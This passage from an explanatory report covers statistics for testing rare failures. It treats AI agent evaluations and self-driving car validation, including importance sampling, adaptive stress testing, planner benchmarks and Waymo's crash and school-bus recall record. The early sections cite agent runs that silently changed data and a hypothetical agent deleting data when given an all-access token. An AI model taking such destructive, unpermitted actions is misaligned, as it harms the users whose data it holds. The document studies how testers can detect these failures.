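The 10,140 runs per model in the business tests could have covered 10,140 different tasks instead of repeating 507. If a dangerous situation occurs in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, a random set of 507 tasks has about a 40% chance of including it, while a set of 10,140 would almost certainly include it. But with only one run per task, testers would be more likely to miss intermittent failures on any given task, so the best balance depends on which problem worries them more. Rabanser and colleagues recommend combining repeated runs with varied conditions, such as renamed data fields and simulated faults.

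The rule of three also applies to situations. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen real sessions contains a particular situation, it probably occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions. But many different situations may be missing, and one of them could be more common than 1 in 1,000. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops bounds on the probability of the most common missing category.

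### Runs that are not independent

Many test sets, like SABENCH, contain groups of very similar tasks built from one template, such as "cancel an order that has already shipped". Each extra run from the same template adds less information than a run on an unrelated task.

Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of runs per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for runs that always agree. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

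Suppose an agent completes 3,000 runs, 25 from each of 120 templates, without a severe failure. If the runs were independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the severe failure rate at 1 in 1,000. If runs from the same template have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, the effective sample size is about 880 and the bound rises to about 1 in 290. If they always have the same outcome, the effective sample size is 120 and the bound is 1 in 40. Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in the rule of three gives only a rough approximation.

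In the tests by Li and colleagues, the success rate of Claude Opus 5 has a standard error of 1.91 points. If the 10,140 runs were independent, it would be about 0.47 points. Repeated runs of one task usually have the same result, so the runs give only as much precision as about 610 independent ones. The equivalent number may be even lower, because the tasks come from a smaller number of workflow templates.

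The tester also can't estimate *ρ* from a test with no failures, because the results don't vary and there is no correlation to measure. The tester has to use a value estimated from more common failures, which may cluster differently.

Running every trial in the same environment can weaken the evidence even more. If all 30,000 runs take place in one sandbox with no valuable data and no powerful credentials, finding no failures is little evidence of how the agent will behave in an office that has both. Kaur shows that a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use unless the tester can justify an assumption about how the two rates are related.

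The bound also assumes that the tester notices every failure. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs. In 67% of them, the agent had changed some data, the run ended normally and the last tool response showed no explicit error. A tester who relied on those signs would have counted these runs as successes. If a checker catches only a third of severe failures, the upper bound after a clean test is about 9/*n* instead of 3/*n*.

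### When more runs stop helping

If a company runs 100,000 independent tests and sees no severe failures, it can rule out failure rates above about 1 in 33,000 with 95% confidence. Ruling out lower rates would require extra assumptions, such as those used to forecast rare failures from small samples. At a rate of 1 in 33,000, a million uses would still cause about 30 severe failures, so a company that can't accept that many needs a different kind of evidence.

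Some of that evidence can come from the design of the system. If the agent has no permission to delete a database, testers don't need to run 30,000 jobs to find out whether it will delete one.

A skilled tester can also search for failures instead of waiting for them. In an example by Kaur, a search has a 90% chance of finding a problem in an unsafe model and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe one. If the search finds nothing, that is as strong evidence that the model is safe as about 4,400 prompts without a failure would be that its failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. These percentages are illustrative, and a real tester would have to measure them, for instance by running the search on a model with a known flaw. Even a search of 100 prompts counts as one trial, because the tester chooses each prompt based on the previous answers.

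Testers can save the most runs by starting in the dangerous situation. Suppose a credential mismatch occurs alongside an all-access token in 1 of 1,000 jobs, and the agent deletes something in 1 of 100 of those. The overall rate is 1 in 100,000, so a tester who samples ordinary jobs needs about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a deletion. Setting up the mismatch and the token in every run reduces that to about 300. If the tester knows how often the situation occurs, importance sampling can then convert the result into a rate for ordinary use.

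Kalra and Paddock reached a similar conclusion about self-driving cars. They recommended adding simulation, tests of specific scenarios and limited pilot programmes to ordinary test-driving, but warned that even these might not establish that the cars were safe before the public started using them.

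## How do driving engineers build tests for rare dangerous situations?

Starting every run in a dangerous situation greatly reduces the testing needed, but the tester has to know which situations are dangerous. There are too many combinations of vehicles, speeds, road layouts and weather to list. Driving engineers have therefore built simulators that steer ordinary traffic towards dangerous situations, and programs that search for crashes. They also collect unusual moments from recordings of real driving.

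### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, attribute the difficulty to two problems that make each other worse. The first is the curse of dimensionality, meaning that the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each variable has 10 settings, 6 variables give a million combinations and 20 variables give 10²⁰. Deep learning works surprisingly well despite this in board games such as Go, which has about 10³⁶⁰ possible games.

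Dangerous events are so rare that nearly all the available data contain almost no information about them, a problem called the curse of rarity. This makes testing difficult, as the RAND calculation of 275 million miles showed, and it also makes learning difficult. Training a neural network involves calculating a small change from each of many examples and applying the average. Examples of uneventful driving contribute nothing useful, on average, to learning how to avoid crashes, but each one still adds random noise.

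Liu and Feng compare training on every example with counting only the dangerous ones and treating the rest as zero. If a fraction *ρ* of the examples are dangerous, and the noise in each example is about the same size whether it is dangerous or not, training on everything gives a variance 1/*ρ* times as large. When one example in a million is dangerous, the variance is a million times as large. The dangerous examples must include near misses as well as crashes, because the network also has to learn how crashes were avoided.

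The usual statistical methods for rare events become unreliable when there are many variables, and deep learning, the usual way to handle many variables, becomes unreliable when the events are rare.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is the main statistical method for rare events. The tester makes dangerous situations more common in the test than they are in real driving, then reduces the weight of each result to compensate.

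Suppose another vehicle cuts in sharply on 1 trip in 10,000, and the self-driving car crashes in 5% of these cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is then 5 per million trips. In 10,000 ordinary simulated trips, a tester would expect one cut-in and probably see no crash.

Now the tester makes the cut-in happen on 1 trip in 10. Out of 10,000 simulated trips, about 1,000 include a cut-in and about 50 end in a crash. Since cut-ins are 1,000 times as common as on the road, each crash counts as a thousandth of a crash:

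estimated crash rate = 50 × 0.001 / 10,000 = 5 per million

The standard error is about 0.7 per million. The tester would need about 10 million ordinary trips to get the same precision.

In general, let *P*(*x*) be the probability of a particular trip *x* in ordinary traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test. The estimate from *n* trips is

estimated crash rate = [*I*(*x*₁)*W*(*x*₁) + … + *I*(*x*ₙ)*W*(*x*ₙ)] / *n*, where *W*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

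and *I* is 1 if the trip ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would average out to the true rate over many repetitions of the test, as long as *q*(*x*) is above zero for every possible trip that could end in a crash.

### How a poor sampling distribution misleads

An unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong in most tests. Suppose the same car also fails to detect debris just beyond the top of a hill. Such debris is present on another 1 trip in 10,000, and the car crashes on 20% of those trips, adding 20 crashes per million trips. The tester doesn't know about this weakness, so such debris is as rare in the test as on the road.

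About 9,000 of the 10,000 simulated trips have no cut-in, and there is an 84% chance that none of them ends in a debris crash. If none does, the tester reports 5 crashes per million with a standard error of 0.7, although the true rate is 25. A single debris crash, which has a weight of 1.11, raises the estimate to about 116 per million. These errors cancel out over many tests, but someone who runs the test once gets an estimate that is far too low or far too high. If the simulator contained no debris, every test would give an answer near 5, however many trips it included.

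The weights also cause trouble when a test changes many things at once, because a trip's weight is the product of the weights of all the moves in it. Suppose that at each of 100 moments, another driver has a 10% chance of braking in ordinary traffic and a 20% chance in the test, and that this braking has no effect on whether the car crashes. The weights then add only noise, and the tester needs about 430 times as many trips as with ordinary sampling for the same precision. With 200 such moments, the tester needs about 180,000 times as many.

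O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, made an early attempt to apply the method to a complete driving system. They simulated 2 km of a Californian highway with the car under test and five other vehicles, whose behaviour came from a model trained on recordings of real traffic. They measured danger by the shortest time to collision during a run. To find a good sampling distribution, they used a program that simulated thousands of runs, selected roughly the most dangerous 1%, shifted the vehicles' starting positions, speeds and driving styles towards those seen in these runs, and repeated the process. The other vehicles ended up boxing in the car under test, with the ones behind it driving 20% faster.

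This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. However, the comparison seems to count only the final 100,000 runs and leave out the search before them, which used 100 rounds of 5,000 runs for one of the two driving systems. The reduction in runs is therefore larger for a tester who can reuse the search's result. One of the estimates also looks low. For a moderately rare event, importance sampling gave 1,080 per million (standard error 95), while 1.3 million plain runs gave 1,330 (standard error 32). The difference could be chance, but a low estimate is also what we would expect if the sampling distribution misses some types of dangerous run.

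### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) achieved much larger speed-ups in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* by changing very little of the traffic. The vehicles around the car under test normally follow a model of human driving built from large recordings of real driving. Every tenth of a second, the program cautiously estimates the chance of a crash within about the next second. At dangerous moments, it picks the most threatening vehicle and the most threatening move, such as a lane change or hard braking. A neural network then sets the probability that the vehicle makes this move, while all the other vehicles continue to drive normally.

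Only a few moves differ from ordinary traffic, so a trip's weight is the product of only a few ratios. This largely avoids the noise that builds up from changing hundreds of moves.

The neural network learns by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. Feng and colleagues remove the uneventful time steps from its training data, when no move by another vehicle would noticeably change the chance of a crash, and join up the remaining steps. In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in and forced the car to brake, and 28 uneventful steps later another vehicle changed lanes into the gap. Removing those steps links the crash directly to the two moves that caused it. On a simulated two-lane highway, 99.78% of all steps were uneventful. Feng and colleagues prove that leaving them out greatly reduces the noise in learning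 without changing its average direction.

On 400-metre trips along this highway, crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the test traffic as in ordinary simulated traffic. Plain simulation needed 190 million trips to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, while the new method needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction is smaller than 20,000-fold because the crashes have unequal weights. By these figures, plain simulation reached the target after about 30 crashes and the new method after about 290, so a weighted crash provided about a tenth as much information as an ordinary one.

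The method was still about 940 times as fast for 25 km trips. It was also about 1,000 times as fast for a second driving model it hadn't been adjusted to, which suggests testers can reuse the trained traffic for similar cars.

Feng and colleagues also drove a real car around two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic to what its sensors detected. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million each for plain sampling. They report that their method is 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, but the upper end comes from these track tests, which used a simplified traffic model to keep the work manageable. The lower end better reflects what the method achieves in realistic traffic.

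The reward penalizes crashes with large weights because they make the estimate noisy. If the network collects its own training data, it can improve its reward by avoiding those crashes. When Feng and colleagues tried this, crashes became more common during training, which looked like progress, but the final test underestimated the crash rate. They solved the problem by collecting the data with a fixed rule in which the threatening vehicle makes the dangerous move with 1% probability.

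The method can also miss crashes because it relies on a surrogate model, a simple stand-in for the car under test, to judge which moments are dangerous. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) note that if the real car is unsafe in situations that the surrogate handles well, the test will rarely include them and may underestimate the crash rate. They combine several surrogates and adjust the weight of each as results come in. This was more efficient than using a single surrogate in simulated overtaking, but it still gives little protection against a weakness that none of the surrogates has.

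### A crash rate for an open-source driving system

Some of the same researchers produced the latest version of this approach. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose that an independent tester give each self-driving car two tests. One resembles a human driving test and covers a fixed list of skills. The other puts the car in simulated city traffic and uses importance sampling to estimate its crash rate.

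*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) applies both tests to Autoware, an open-source driving system. For each of 14 skills, Autoware drove between 33 and 99 generated cases three times each, with extra cases at high levels of risk. A single collision in any run meant failing the skill. Autoware passed 6 of the 14. It failed unprotected left turns, where it collided in 2.6% of cases, and also failed the skill of handling pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, where it collided in 79%. Because the cases overrepresent risky situations, these percentages are not estimates of how often Autoware would collide on the road.

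The estimated crash rate in simulated traffic was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. The test also uncovered a fault that made the car stop unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, which Autoware's developers then fixed. But a crash every 330 miles is frequent enough that plain simulation would have revealed the problem within a few thousand miles. The result therefore provides little evidence of how well the method would work on a car about as safe as a human driver, where testers need it most.

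Liu and colleagues included the skills test partly because an earlier study found that over 90% of self-driving car crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. That is a good reason to test ordinary situations too, but it doesn't show that they are more dangerous per mile, since most driving is ordinary.

According to *TeraSim* (2025), the simulator used for the crash-rate test can also produce several unlikely events in a single trip. A list of fixed scenarios would probably miss such sequences, because people writing a list usually think of one hazard at a time.

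### Searching for the likeliest crash

A developer who only wants to find faults can search for crashes without estimating a crash rate. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a network to control the eight vehicles nearest the car under test, rewarding it only for crashes. In one of the crashes it found, three vehicles surrounded the car from different sides. Real drivers would hardly ever do this by accident, so a developer might reasonably ignore it.

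Adaptive stress testing searches for likely crashes. Engineers used it on aircraft collision-avoidance systems before others applied it to cars. At each step, the search chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian speeding up or an error in a sensor reading. It loses more points the less probable the disturbance is, and many more if the run ends without a crash. The highest-scoring run is therefore the most probable sequence of events that ends in a crash.

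Suppose the search finds two crashes. In one, a pedestrian makes two unusual moves, each with a probability of 1 in 100, so the sequence has a probability of 1 in 10,000. In the other, the pedestrian makes a single move with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The second crash is ten times as likely, so it gets the better score, and a developer would probably want to fix it first.

Adaptive stress testing can't provide a failure rate, because that would require adding up the probabilities of all the sequences that end in a crash. The most likely one might have a probability of 1 in 100 million. If it is the only one, the total is the same, but if there are 100,000 with about the same probability, the total is about 1 in 1,000. The search therefore gives only a lower bound on the failure rate. The share of its runs that end in a crash isn't a failure rate either, because it depends on how long and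 how well the program searched.

O'Kelly and colleagues make a similar objection to falsification, the general term for searching for any crash at all. They argue that a developer can't tell which faults matter most without knowing how likely each crash is. Adaptive stress testing partly addresses this by ranking the crashes it finds.

### Collecting rare moments from the road

Developers can look for rare situations in recordings instead of simulating them. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's collection of 4,021 driving segments, each 20 seconds long. Waymo's software uses fixed rules and a language model to search recordings for situations in 11 categories. Examples include a cyclist losing control, a pedestrian hidden by bad weather and an emergency vehicle blocking the road.

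To measure how rare these situations are, Xu and colleagues applied the search to 6,391,012 miles of recent driving. It selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving roughly 0.03% of the total. At the crash rate that Liu and colleagues use, human drivers would have about 19 crashes over the full distance. WOD-E2E therefore consists mostly of demanding situations, which are much more common than severe outcomes.

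The search relies on labels that Waymo's own software adds to the recordings, such as the positions of other vehicles and pedestrians. The collection may therefore be missing hazards that the software failed to detect, which are especially important for testing.

Raters find the moment when the driver or car has to make a decision, then rate three possible paths from 0 to 10. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a major fault, such as a collision or breaking the law, and 1 for a minor one, such as braking unnecessarily. A planner, the part of a driving system that chooses the path, gets the rating of the path it matches best, and its score falls as it moves away from that path. The planner's score can't go below 4, so a plan to drive into a pedestrian could still get 4 out of 10, and averaging over all the segments would hide that failure further.

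In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) selected clips by how hard the driving was. They started with more than 100,000 clips from recordings that engineers at the self-driving company Motional had already filtered. A language model rated each clip from 1 to 10, and human experts checked those rated 5 or higher, confirming about 82%. The final set contains 20,000 clips.

| Rating | What happens | Share of final clips |
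|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | Something unusual makes the car adjust its driving | 81.3% |
| 7–8 | The car has to manage a serious risk | 18.3% |
| 9–10 | A collision is imminent, or the hazard is extremely unusual | 0.4% |

Even after this selection, only about 80 clips are in the most critical band. The test set has 1,000 clips in about the same proportions, so it should contain about four from that band. A planner that handled all four could still fail on up to 53% of such clips, by the exact version of the rule of three. Huang and colleagues note that the share of clips in each band describes their collection, not how often such events happen in ordinary driving.

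The selection rule may also exclude some of the most useful clips. An unusual object or event gets a high rating only if it changes what the car does, so a clip of the car driving past a child at the roadside without slowing down may get a low rating. That is sensible for finding examples of good driving, but a tester would want to see that clip.

Both collections are also limited because the other vehicles in a recording can't respond to a new plan. If a planner brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recording can't show whether the car behind would have stopped in time. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't measure such interactions, or whether a car would recover from a small mistake.

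### What each kind of test is good for

| Kind of test | Finds failures | Estimates a failure rate | Ranks systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving or plain simulation | Slowly, if they are rare | Yes, with enough miles | Yes, with enough miles |
| Importance sampling, including dense reinforcement learning | Quickly, where the sampling distribution covers them | Yes, for the simulated traffic | Yes, if it covers the weaknesses of every system |
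| Adaptive stress testing | Quickly, starting with likely ones | No, only a lower bound | Poorly, because results depend on the search |
| Fixed list of skills | Only in the listed situations | No | Yes, on the listed situations |
| Collection of road recordings | Only in the kinds of situation collected | No | Yes, on the clips collected |

A developer can combine several of these tests. If the developer finds through adaptive stress testing that the car crashes into debris beyond a hill, they can make debris more common in the importance-sampling test to estimate the crash rate more accurately. They can then use recordings to check how often such debris really occurs.

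### If the simulator is wrong about rare events

Importance sampling estimates how often a car would crash in the simulator, and simulators are most likely to be wrong about rare events. In the earlier example, the tester assumed that cut-ins happen on 1 trip in 10,000. If the real figure is 1 in 2,000, the crash rate from cut-ins is 25 per million instead of 5. Running more simulated trips would reduce the standard error but would not correct this mistake.

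Liu and Feng point out that dangerous behaviour by other drivers may have a probability of about one in a million, so a tiny absolute error in the model can be huge relative to that probability. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) criticizes existing simulations of dangerous driving for unrealistic behaviour and vehicle movement, and for the wrong mix of situations. Its simulator, CrashSim, looks up real crashes from similar scenes and uses them to guide the other vehicles.

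Researchers can check a simulator against crash records. Simulated human drivers in the study by Liu and colleagues crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan data. The mix of crash types and locations was also similar to that in Ann Arbor. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker if the researchers used the same kind of crash data to tune the simulated drivers. The comparison also covers only human drivers, who may behave differently around a self-driving car, for instance by running into the back of one that brakes unexpectedly.

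Some hazards are missing from the simulator. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, but not the weather. Autoware's estimated crash rate applies only to daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather, on roads with a 30 mph limit. Neither estimate can include crashes caused by snow.

The objection is much weaker when the purpose is to find faults. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that their method can still find dangerous situations when its traffic model is inaccurate. A developer can then recreate a simulated crash on a test track, and if the real car fails too, the fault is real regardless of how often the situation occurs.

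Comparing two cars in the same simulator is more reliable than estimating either car's crash rate, but only if the cars have similar weaknesses. If both crash mainly when another vehicle cuts in front of them, an error in the estimated frequency of cut-ins changes both crash rates by about the same factor, and the ranking stays the same. If one car crashes in cut-ins and the other hits debris, the ranking depends on how common each hazard is. Testers can publish the crash rate for each hazard separately from its estimated frequency, so that others can correct the frequencies when they have better road data.

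## What have driving tests and road records shown that their averages did not?

A planner can score well on a collection of rare situations and still plan dangerous moves in many of them if the score doesn't measure danger. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, using a method called FluidTest. For scenes from WOD-E2E, Waymo's collection of unusual driving moments, they showed people the planner's path next to the expert driver's and asked whether the planner's path posed a threat that the expert's did not.

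### What the usual scores measure

Average displacement error (ADE) is the average distance between the planner's path and the expert's. If the planner puts the car at points *p*₁ to *p*ₙ over the next few seconds, and the expert was at *e*₁ to *e*ₙ at the same times, then

ADE = (|*p*₁ − *e*₁| + … + |*p*ₙ − *e*ₙ|) / *n*

where |*p* − *e*| is the distance in metres. Final displacement error uses only the last point. Both are cheap to calculate because they need nothing except a recording.

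Average displacement error (ADE) penalises a metre of error equally in every direction. A planner that drifts an average of 1 metre to the left, into oncoming traffic, therefore scores better than one that brakes a little earlier than the expert and is 3 metres behind on average.

WOD-E2E bases its rater feedback score on the rated example path most similar to the planner's path. The score is inaccurate if none of the examples is much like the planner's path or if the raters overlooked a danger.

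Other benchmarks score driving with rules. NAVSIM's gated score checks for a short list of events during a few seconds of simulated driving, in which the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. A planner that accelerates when it should give way can therefore get through the simulation without hitting anyone and receive full marks.

Scores like this saturate, meaning that good planners all score close to the maximum. Each term in the formula stops at 1, so a planner that avoids the listed events in nearly every scene can hardly score any higher, even if it often does dangerous things that aren't on the list. Sun and colleagues report that planners' scores in simulation can quickly approach or pass those of human drivers.

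Rules can also be too harsh. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collected moments when rules like NAVSIM's gave human drivers low scores. Annotators judged the driving reasonable in about 85% of the 33,577 samples. A driver might have crossed a lane line to get around an obstacle. That share overstates how often the rules are wrong, because the samples came from cases where the rules and the driver disagreed. But when the same team rescored current planners with a method that accounts for the situation, the planners did better than their usual scores suggested. A rule-based average can evidently penalize good driving in some scenes and hide bad driving in others.

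### Added threats in 151 scenes

Sun, Zheng and colleagues excluded from FluidTest any scene where the future was too uncertain to judge, the expert kept a constant speed, or camera errors would have put the paths in the wrong place on the image. This left 151 scenes. They tested three planners: Poutine, which is based on a vision-language model; RAP, a more conventional neural network; and VMA, which they developed themselves. Poutine's code wasn't available, so they built their own version.

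Annotators could answer yes, no or not sure. A set of AI models then sorted each threat into one of 32 types, drawn from California's driver handbook, and people decided the cases the models couldn't settle. The main result is the share of scenes with no added threat. The table instead gives the share with an added threat and the three largest categories of threat.

| Planner | ADE | Any added threat | Collision | Priority (who goes first) | Poor-quality driving |
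|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 | 65% | 17% | 10% | 33% |
| VMA | 2.46 | 53% | 16% | 7% | 28% |
| RAP | 2.62 | 51% | 9% | 12% | 29% |

The closer each of the three planners stayed to the expert, the more often it added threats. This is limited evidence of a pattern, because their errors in matching the expert differ by less than 20 centimetres, and chance alone would rank three planners in exactly opposite orders on the two measures one time in six.

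The results within scenes are better evidence. When Sun, Zheng and colleagues sorted the scenes into ten bands by rater feedback score, people still found an added threat in 40% of the scenes in the highest band. That is lower than the overall rates of 51% to 65%, so the score contains some information about danger, but a high score is far from a guarantee of safety.

Three of the scenes with a perfect 10 show how this happens. In one, the expert gave way to a cyclist, but neither the planner nor the top-rated example path did. In another, the expert waited for the full five seconds, while RAP and the top-rated example both crept into a junction with crossing traffic. In the third, VMA headed for the edge of the road during a left turn, but its path was close enough to a top-rated example to get the same rating.

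Displacement was a better guide to threats than the human ratings were. For a single planner, larger displacement errors tended to go with more threats, especially when measured over five seconds instead of three, because many mistakes become visible only once the car has started a turn or moved into a gap. The relationship was weaker when comparing different planners.

### How far to trust the threat labels

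The labels are deliberately cautious. Annotators had to count any plausible extra risk, including one that might appear only later, so a threat is much less serious than a crash. They also looked only for ways the planner was worse than the expert, so if it made one scene more dangerous and ten scenes safer, they would record only the added danger.

FluidTest's NATR, the share of scenes without an added threat, does not weight threats by severity. Half of Poutine's 65% comes from poor-quality driving, which includes drifting within a lane for no reason and driving too slowly. Such a scene counts the same as one where the car is heading for a parked truck. RAP leads VMA by 2 points overall and by 7 on collision threats alone, but VMA is better by 5 points on priority. Someone choosing between these two planners would need to decide how much each kind of threat matters, and 151 scenes are too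 few to measure the less common kinds well.

Even the gap between Poutine and RAP is uncertain. The published counts are 80 scenes with a threat for Poutine and 63 for RAP, including 46 scenes that both share. These counts match the percentages if about 123 scenes received a definite answer. Poutine alone added a threat in 34 scenes, and RAP alone in 17. If the planners were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would happen about 2% of the time, or 7% after correcting for the three possible pairs of planners.

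Sun, Zheng and colleagues argue that their measure is more stable than the others because it picks out the same hard scenes for different planners. Of the scenes where RAP added a threat, Poutine also added one in 73%. But Poutine added a threat in 65% of all scenes, so chance alone would give an overlap of about 65%. When they instead took each planner's worst tenth of scenes by displacement, the two lists overlapped by 56%, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Displacement seems to be better at finding scenes that are hard for different planners.

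The annotators agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.71, but this figure covers only three researchers from the project. Two other annotators, who hadn't had the same training, were less consistent. Half of the labels for VMA took under five seconds each. An ordinary AI model can't yet replace the annotators. In a small test, a version of GPT-5.4 caught only 8% of the threats, although models trained on the labels did much better.

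These percentages don't measure how often a car would be in danger on an ordinary trip, because WOD-E2E consists of unusual scenes. They also don't apply to Waymo's robotaxis, which use a different system and have a long record on the road.

### 271 million miles without a driver

Waymo publishes data on its crashes in five metropolitan areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles there with no human driver. The table gives crashes per million miles.

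| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The benchmark comes from police records of crashes in the same counties, and from official estimates of how far people drove there. It includes only passenger vehicles, and leaves out freeways. Because some neighbourhoods are more dangerous than others, Waymo weights the human crash rate in each area by its own mileage:

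expected crashes = *m*₁*h*₁ + *m*₂*h*₂ + …

where *m* is the number of miles Waymo drove in an area and *h* is the human crash rate there. This is the same idea as weighting strata by real use, and it makes a big difference. The benchmark for serious crashes is almost four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

The comparison counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes for both Waymo and human drivers. If two human drivers hit each other, the benchmark counts two vehicles, since each had a crash while covering its own miles. Waymo's count includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

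People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the benchmark for injury crashes, assuming that 32% of them go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the figures for airbags and serious injuries, so they probably understate its reductions slightly.

The 95% reduction is based on only three serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected. If the benchmark is exactly right, three crashes are compatible with a true reduction of about 85% to 99%. Waymo also needs a police report to count a crash as serious, and lists it as unknown until it gets one. One or two unresolved cases could change the estimate, but the reduction would still be large.

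Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more often than human drivers do. Waymo's cars have now driven almost exactly that far, but Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. It says it hasn't yet driven far enough to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

Outside critics make some of the same points. Quartz, summarizing a Los Angeles Times report, says analysts have noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped, and that severe crashes are too rare to give large counts. Critics also want more independent studies, since much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. But Waymo's methods have been peer reviewed, and anyone can download the crash list and repeat the calculation.

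The choice of which human drivers to compare against is more debatable. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and sober, attentive ones would be harder to beat. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. It does cite a comparison of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than those in newer cars, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

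Reporting crashes at several levels of severity is much better than giving one pooled rate, which would mostly reflect minor injuries. Waymo also includes deaths in its serious category, since otherwise a car that killed people instead of seriously injuring them would appear to have improved.

The reduction in injury crashes also varies in the breakdown by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected, a reduction of 96%. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, a reduction of 48%. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Neither breakdown has a row for a car driving past a stopped school bus.

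### A fault that came with a software update

In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a school bus that was letting children off. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, so other traffic had to wait. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, 2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children, and continued past the stop arm. The agency, which regulates vehicle safety in the US, learned of the incident from the news and opened an investigation. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

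In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Waymo had designed its cars not to block buses. An update released in August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes misclassified a car stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car started moving again while the bus's stop arm was still out.

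This was a negative flip on the road. The feature for keeping out of the way was older, but the behaviour appeared only with the update. Waymo's crash record couldn't have shown it, because the record combines every software version and none of these incidents ended in a collision. Engineers found the cause in October by studying one stratum, encounters with stopped buses, where the rate at which cars passed the bus had increased.

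Waymo installed a fix in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then, it knew of 12 citations related to the fault. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars were now better than human drivers in this situation.

The school district in Austin, Texas (Austin ISD) was not reassured. It had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week, and five of them came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one of those five, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Some of the five cars may not have received the fix yet, since the rollout took until 17 November, but the delay can't explain what happened after that date.

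On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, the car then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the stop arms. A change to the driving software might not have prevented this, because a person made the mistake. Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop.

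On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA wrote in its filing that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified occurred after 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed.

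Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which also notes that NHTSA's filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential. The lack of citations is encouraging but doesn't prove there were no violations. Schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires someone to notice the violation and act on it. The first incident that Waymo traced to the fault never led to a citation.

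### How both records can be right

The crash record covers collisions over all miles, while school-bus violations occur in one uncommon situation. A car can therefore be far better than people at avoiding crashes and still fail to wait reliably for a stopped school bus.

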